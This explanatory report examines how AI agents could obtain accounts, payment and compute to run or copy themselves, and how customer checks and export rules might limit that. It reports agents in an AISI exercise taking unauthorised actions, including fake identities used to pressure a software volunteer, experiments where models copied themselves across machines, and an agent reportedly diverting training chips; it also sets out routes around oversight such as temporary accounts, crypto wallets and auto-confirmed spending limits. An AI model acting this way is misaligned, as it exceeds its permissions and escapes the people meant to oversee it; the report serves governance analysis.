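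The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found something similar in its own tests that month. AISI's *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise across seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent created several fake identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

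One agent also left public messages telling other agents how to reuse the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. AISI terminated all the runs within an hour of the alert but then had to work with GitHub, where much of this took place, to remove what the agents had left behind. Stopping an agent doesn't close the accounts it has opened elsewhere, and the person who stops it may not know they exist.

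AISI's rate and Anthropic's aren't really comparable, although AISI's, at 10 runs in 122 or about 8%, is nearly 2,000 times higher. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse, and a mistake in some of its instructions led agents to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution. Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude could have reached the internet. Neither rate is a good estimate for an agent doing office work with its normal safeguards on.

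### From an account to a running server

None of these agents rented a server. To run itself on rented computing power, an agent would have to open an account, pass any identity checks, pay, install and start a model on the server, and stay online.

AISI began to measure these abilities with RepliBench, a set of tests it published in 2025. The tests include passing the know-your-customer checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto a server and keeping their access to it.

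These were simplified versions of the real tasks, and AISI thought the models of the time were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tests also scored each ability separately. If an agent had a 60% chance of completing each of the five steps, and the chances were independent, it would complete all five about 8% of the time. At 90% per step, it would complete them about 59% of the time. Moderate progress on every step can make overall success much more likely. A real agent could also retry the steps it failed.

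| Step | In tests built for the purpose | On the real internet |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | Simplified tasks | Email and software registry accounts, during hacking exercises |
| Passing identity checks | Simplified know-your-customer tasks | No reported success with a formal check |
| Paying | Simplified purchases of computing power | One agent tried and failed to get money for a phone number |
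| Deploying | Working copies of open models on prepared machines | No reported case on an agent's own initiative |
| Staying online | Among the weakest areas in AISI's 2025 results | No reported case |

Payment may be the hardest step for an agent with no human partner. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), which considers whether agents could support themselves, points out that they struggle to use banks because they have no legal identity. Such an agent would depend on services that accept cryptocurrency for access to AI models and servers, and the paper says a growing number of these services exist. It argues that this arrangement is feasible but doesn't report an agent supporting itself this way.

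Running a modest model costs little. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a server with one A100 chip, enough for some capable open models, costs $1–2 an hour. At that rate, running one copy for 30 days would cost between $720 and $1,440.

An agent that already holds a valid cloud credential can use cloud computing without opening an account, passing an identity check or paying. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who gave language models access to a cluster of machines managed by Kubernetes. Under operational pressure, more than half of the models tried to copy themselves. An agent with access to a cluster seems a more immediate concern than one with a cryptocurrency wallet, because companies already give agents this access to manage their clusters.

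### Machines that need no cloud account

An agent can also avoid cloud accounts by running on a machine it already controls. Air and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Palisade, tested this by telling an agent on one machine to break into a second machine, copy a complete open AI model onto it and start the model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

| Model | Success when the model didn't refuse | Successes in all runs |
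|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 29 of 40 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 12 of 82 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 19% | 9 of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 16 of 59 |

The Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they instead installed a Qwen model, which anyone can download. The headline rates exclude refusals, which makes a large difference for GPT-5.4 because it refused more than half the time. Refusals offer some protection against casual users, but Air and colleagues found that the Qwen models refused inconsistently, and anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safety training.

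The copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to others in the US, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after a single initial instruction. Long chains of copies were probably still unreliable. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of attempts at a first copy, 9% at a second and 6% at a third, and each stage began from a copy that had worked. If those rates are independent, all three stages would succeed in a row about once in 1,000 attempts, though newer models would probably do better.

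The test was much easier than the real internet. Each target had one simple weakness, no defences, and login details stored where an agent could find them. The instructions told the agent which machine to attack. Each target also had chips powerful enough to run the model, which few machines on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines would be the main obstacle.

Müller and colleagues may have had this experiment in mind when they wrote, in their reply to Boudry, that AI systems had made unauthorised copies of themselves. The copying did happen, but researchers ordered it and supplied the machines. Air and colleagues report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-copying in its evaluations, and Anthropic says that Claude didn't copy itself out in any of the July incidents.

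There is one reported case of an agent taking computing power without being told to. The agent, ROME, reportedly diverted chips during its own training. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced ROME, describes a training system in which agents act inside sandboxes, environments meant to isolate them from other systems. If the report is right, ROME needed no new cloud credential because its developers had already paid for the chips and were running it on them.

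Despite these results, developers have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy once required stronger safeguards for models that could replicate autonomously, but the 2026 version dropped that trigger, according to Air and colleagues. OpenAI moved the ability to a research category, so it no longer affects whether a model can be released.

A cloud provider may be able to stop an agent that takes over a machine, because the machine may be rented. All four machines in the demonstration were rented from three different companies, and each company could have switched off the machines it owned. But the provider would first have to notice the takeover. It would have received no request for a new server, only seen more activity on one that a customer was already paying for. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while Air and colleagues cite a median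 of ten days for organisations to detect an intrusion.

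## Who can open a cloud account, and who is behind it?

The account is the outermost credential in a cloud, and every key and role inside it depends on whoever opened it and pays for it. Programs in an account share its quota, but a program that could open accounts might escape this limit, because each new account would add another quota.

Providers usually ask a new customer for some combination of an email address, a phone number and a payment card. They do this mainly to get paid and to keep out fraudsters, but these requirements have also meant that a person normally took part in opening an account. In 2026 some companies began removing these steps so that AI agents could sign up on their users' behalf.

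### How an agent opens an account

In April 2026 Cloudflare and the payments company Stripe released a protocol that lets an agent open an account, start a paid subscription and receive an API token. Cloudflare (2026) describes how the protocol works in Stripe Projects, a tool that people and agents operate with typed commands. Suppose Ana, who has a Stripe account but no Cloudflare account, asks a coding agent to build a website and put it online.

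1. Ana signs in to Stripe and starts a project.
2. The agent requests a catalogue of services and chooses what the website needs. Ana doesn't have to know what Cloudflare sells.
3. Stripe vouches for Ana's identity. Cloudflare finds no account under her email address, so it creates one and returns an API token, which the agent can use.
4. The agent buys a web address. Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token, so Cloudflare can charge Ana without the agent ever seeing her card number. If Ana has no card on file, the agent asks her to add one.
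5. The agent uses the API token to put the website online.

Ana has to sign in to Stripe, accept Cloudflare's terms and supply a card. If she already had a Cloudflare account, she would also have to grant the agent access to it. By default, the agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider.

An agent can skip some of these human steps. For scripts and agents, Stripe documents one option that accepts a provider's terms without asking and another that answers confirmation prompts automatically. A single command changes the spending limit, without prompts if the caller includes the new amount. Stripe documents no separate approval by a person, so an agent that can run Stripe's commands may be able to raise its own limit. The limit also applies to each provider separately, so an agent that uses three providers can spend $300 a month.

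Stripe's assurance covers who is signed in, but it doesn't show that Ana wanted this account or that the agent understood her. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* quotes a viewer of Cloudflare's demonstration video who noticed that the user asked for the address superseal.club but the agent got superseal.cc.

The assurance is also only as good as Stripe's checks on its users. Cloudflare says any platform with signed-in users can take Stripe's place in the protocol. If a platform that requires only an email address did so, anyone with an email address could get a Cloudflare account through it, unless Cloudflare added its own checks.

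### Accounts with nobody behind them

Two months later Cloudflare dropped the sign-up too. According to Cloudflare's *Temporary accounts for AI agent deployments* (2026), an agent with no Cloudflare credentials can now put a program online in a temporary account. Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque explain in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* that many agents now work in the background, with nobody to click through a form. When such an agent tries to deploy a program, Cloudflare's tool presents the temporary option. The agent then gets an account, an API token and a link a person can use to claim the account.

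These accounts are too small to run a large AI model. Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)* lists limits such as 1,000 website files and one database of up to 100 megabytes. According to the tool's notice, continuing means accepting the terms, which a person may never see. Before Cloudflare creates an account, the caller's computer must solve a puzzle. In the documentation's example, this takes 16 million calculations, each depending on the one before. The puzzle slows down anyone who opens accounts in bulk, but a program can solve it as easily as a person can.

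If nobody claims the account within 60 minutes, Cloudflare deletes it and everything in it. This is a good design for a human checkpoint, because the program stops unless somebody decides to keep it. But the agent can open another temporary account when the first one expires. Cloudflare limits how often it creates these accounts and may reject requests that look like abuse, so an agent without a human partner would have to get past those controls every hour.

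### Which providers have joined?

Stripe Projects had 32 providers when Stripe opened it to everyone. It had 49 when Banna announced another expansion in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*, and Stripe's documentation listed more than 60 by late November 2026.

Many of the providers on the list sell databases, email or analytics. The most important ones for computing power are hosting companies such as Railway, Render and Fly.io, services such as E2B and Daytona that run code in sandboxes, and OpenRouter, which sells access to AI models. AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud are not on the list, and InfoQ reported in May that all three still required a person to create the account. An agent can therefore use the protocol to get ordinary servers and access to hosted models, but not a large cluster of AI chips at one of the three biggest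 clouds.

It's unclear how many accounts agents have opened. Banna reports that agents make 70% of the requests for Stripe's own services that come through its command-line tool. This is good evidence that agents use Stripe, but most of those requests may be unrelated to opening accounts elsewhere.

### Paying from a wallet

Some sellers don't require buyers to have an account. Under a payment standard called x402, an agent sends a request to a service, which replies with a price. The agent signs a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet and resends the request with proof of payment, and the service then fulfills the request. Payment is usually in USDC, a digital token worth one US dollar and issued by Circle. Circle's *Agent Marketplace* lists services that agents can buy this way with "no accounts, and no API keys". Circle continuously checks sellers' wallets against sanctions lists but describes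 no such check on buyers.

Some sellers also advertise AI chips for rent without an identity check. BlockEden.xyz's *io.net Agent Cloud* (2026) describes a service launched in March 2026 that lets agents rent groups of AI chips this way and pay in USDC or ordinary money. BlockEden.xyz is a blockchain company writing about a product announcement, and it gives no figures on how much agents use the service. GPUFlow rents out chips for cryptocurrency and advertises that it does no verification. It argues that identity checks come from banks and card companies, so a platform that takes neither bank nor card payments doesn't need them.

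Stablecoin Insider's *How to Accept x402 USDC Payments from AI Agents (2026)* (2026) gives the x402 standard's own count of 75.4 million transactions worth $24.2 million in 30 days, as of late August. That total covers anything an agent might buy, including data and software. The average payment was 32 cents. That would buy about 11 minutes on one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, which the research firm Sacra says rents for around $1.74 an hour on the marketplace Vast.ai.

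For comparison, Stripe says that Runpod, a mid-sized cloud provider that specialises in AI chips, has more than $120 million in annual recurring revenue, or about $10 million a month. All x402 payments together come to about two and a half times that, and computing is probably a small part of them. The count of roughly 94,000 buyers is also hard to interpret, because one person or program can have many wallets.

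A wallet isn't completely anonymous, because blockchain payments are public and most people buy their first tokens from an exchange that checks identities. But the seller of the computing power doesn't learn who the buyer is, and an agent that earned its tokens by selling a service might never have dealt with an exchange. There is little evidence yet that agents buy much computing power with tokens.

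### Proposals to identify large customers

Know-your-customer checks come from banking, where they establish who a customer is before an account is opened. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed extending them to computing in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Their scheme would cover only customers who use enough computing to develop the most advanced AI models. The US government would set the computing threshold and change it as the technology developed. Providers would verify customers above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim see an advantage over limits on chip sales, because a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time.

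*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues, proposes that cloud providers secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules. Heim and colleagues argue that providers can estimate how much computing a job uses, and recognise what type of job it is, largely from information they already have rather than by inspecting customers' code and data.

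The amount is a simple product:

C = n × p × u × t

C is the total number of operations, n the number of chips, p each chip's maximum speed, u the share of that speed the job achieves and t the running time. The provider knows n, p and t because it uses them to calculate the bill, and it can estimate u.

In 2023 a US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training most kinds of AI model. An H100 working at 40% of its maximum speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a developer would need about 32,000 of them to reach that threshold in 90 days. At $2.40 an hour for each H100, the lowest price Sacra gives for a year's reservation, this would cost about $165 million, so any provider would notice the customer.

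The type of job is harder to determine. In a traditional training run, thousands of chips exchange data almost constantly for weeks, while a finished model's activity rises and falls with user demand. The difference has become less clear since 2024, because developers now train models partly by having them produce large numbers of answers and learn from the results. From outside, producing those answers looks much like ordinary use.

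Both proposals would establish who is responsible for the account, but not whether a person or an agent was giving the orders. If Ana passed the check and then let an agent run everything, the provider would know whom to call, but Ana might not know what the agent was doing.

### The law in late 2026

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and have their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule seems never to have taken effect. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement in January 2025.

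The Cloud Security Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, was much weaker. It would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The bill would have little point if providers already had a general duty to check and report. Its sponsors complained that Chinese customers could still rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. The Remote Access Security Act would close that gap by extending export-control law to the remote use of controlled chips. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it had evidently not become law by June.

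The Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), then acted under its existing powers. Since 2009 it had held that export controls don't apply to providing cloud computing capacity, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, narrows that exemption considerably. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round limits on chip exports by renting the chips in a third country.

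Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

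The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. That many would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so the rule covers customers far smaller than those Egan and Heim had in mind.

The rule gives data centres a strong reason to find out who owns their customers, and Morrison Foerster advises operators to review their customer checks. But the rule depends on where a company is headquartered, regardless of what the chips are for or whether a person controls them. An American or French company could rent 10,000 chips for an unsupervised AI system without triggering the remote-access provision.

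Another US policy makes the chip buyer responsible for checking customers. Under licence conditions from January (Federal Register, 2026), a recipient of certain AI chips in China has to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. The US government therefore relies on a company in China to check its own customers, and those checks are hard to verify from Washington.

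India has had a broader rule since 2022. Its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, requires cloud providers and data centres to record customers' validated names, addresses and reasons for using the service, and to keep the records for at least five years. GPUFlow's claim that no regulation requires identity checks for renting computing power is therefore wrong for India, though it seems broadly right for the US.

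### Does size decide who is right?

Critics of customer checks point to resellers, stolen identities, privacy, foreign providers and privately owned hardware. These objections hold for smaller customers, but supporters are right that the largest jobs need so many chips that only a few companies can supply them.

| Chips (H100 or similar) | Cost per month at $2.40 an hour | What they could do | Would customer checks work? |
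|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | $1,700–$14,000 | Run a few copies of a capable open model | Rarely |
| About 100 | $170,000 | Run dozens to hundreds of copies | Only if one seller supplies most of them |
| About 760 | $1.3 million | Run hundreds of copies, or train a medium-sized model | Often, if they are in one place |
| About 32,000 | $55 million | Complete 10²⁶ operations in 90 days | Yes, unless the user owns the chips |

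A user who needs only a few chips doesn't have to rent them. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models that copied themselves in the experiment by Air and colleagues, has 27 billion parameters. With each parameter compressed to four bits, the model takes up about 13.5 gigabytes and fits on a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Universities, companies and hobbyists own many suitable machines, and no cloud provider can see what runs on them.

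Small renters also have many sellers to choose from. Sacra reports that Vast.ai offers over 17,000 chips from 350 hosts. If one host started asking for passports, a customer could switch to another, or to a service that accepts payment from a crypto wallet.

Stolen and borrowed identities defeat the checks at this level too. An intruder with a leaked key works inside the account of a customer who has already passed the checks. A willing person can also open an account and hand it to an agent, much as criminals pay people for the use of their bank accounts. AI models have passed simplified identity checks in tests, but an agent doesn't need to pass them if a person opens the account for it.

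Lowering the threshold to catch small users would make the privacy objection much stronger. A rule for customers who spend more than $1 million a month affects few people, most of whom already have a contract with the provider. If the rule covered everyone who rents a server, providers would have to store identity documents for millions of ordinary customers, and thieves would want those records. A rule that broad may also drive providers away. India's rule extends to VPN companies, which hide customers' internet addresses, and several of them removed their servers from the country.

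In the middle range, the result depends on whether the customer can split the work. Someone who wants to run 1,000 copies of an agent, each on its own chip, could rent 50 chips from each of 20 providers, and no provider would see an unusual order. The November rule has a similar weakness. It adds up computing power across data centres that operate as one, but a company could apparently stay below the threshold by renting from several that aren't linked.

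Money is still an obstacle for an agent acting alone. Renting 1,000 chips at $1.74 per chip per hour costs about $42,000 a day, and the agent in Anthropic's July review couldn't pay for a phone number. Money wouldn't stop an agent with a rich backer or access to a company's budget.

Splitting works much less well for training a very large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and connections between distant sites are slow. Developers have found ways to train across several sites with less communication, so splitting may become more practical. For now, somebody who needs 32,000 chips at once has to negotiate with one of a few providers, prove they can pay and often wait months for delivery. Somebody using a stolen card or a false name would be unlikely to get through that process.

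Resellers are a bigger problem at this scale. A company could rent 1,000 chips in its own name and sublet each one to a different customer, and the provider would see one respectable customer instead of a thousand. The 2024 proposal dealt with this by extending the checks to foreign resellers. A check at the original provider would reveal that the reseller existed, and the provider could require the reseller by contract to identify its own large customers.

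Foreign providers can undercut a rule that applies in only one country, but the US has some influence over them because most use chips designed by American companies. The November rule applies to those chips wherever they are, so a data centre that uses them isn't exempt because it is in Malaysia. The rule gives the US much less influence over data centres that use Chinese-designed chips.

Private ownership of data centres matters again for the largest AI companies. Google, for example, trains its models in its own data centres, so a check on cloud customers would miss it, and no outside provider could refuse it service. But there are few such companies, and their sites are too large and use too much electricity to hide, so a government could ask them directly what they are doing.
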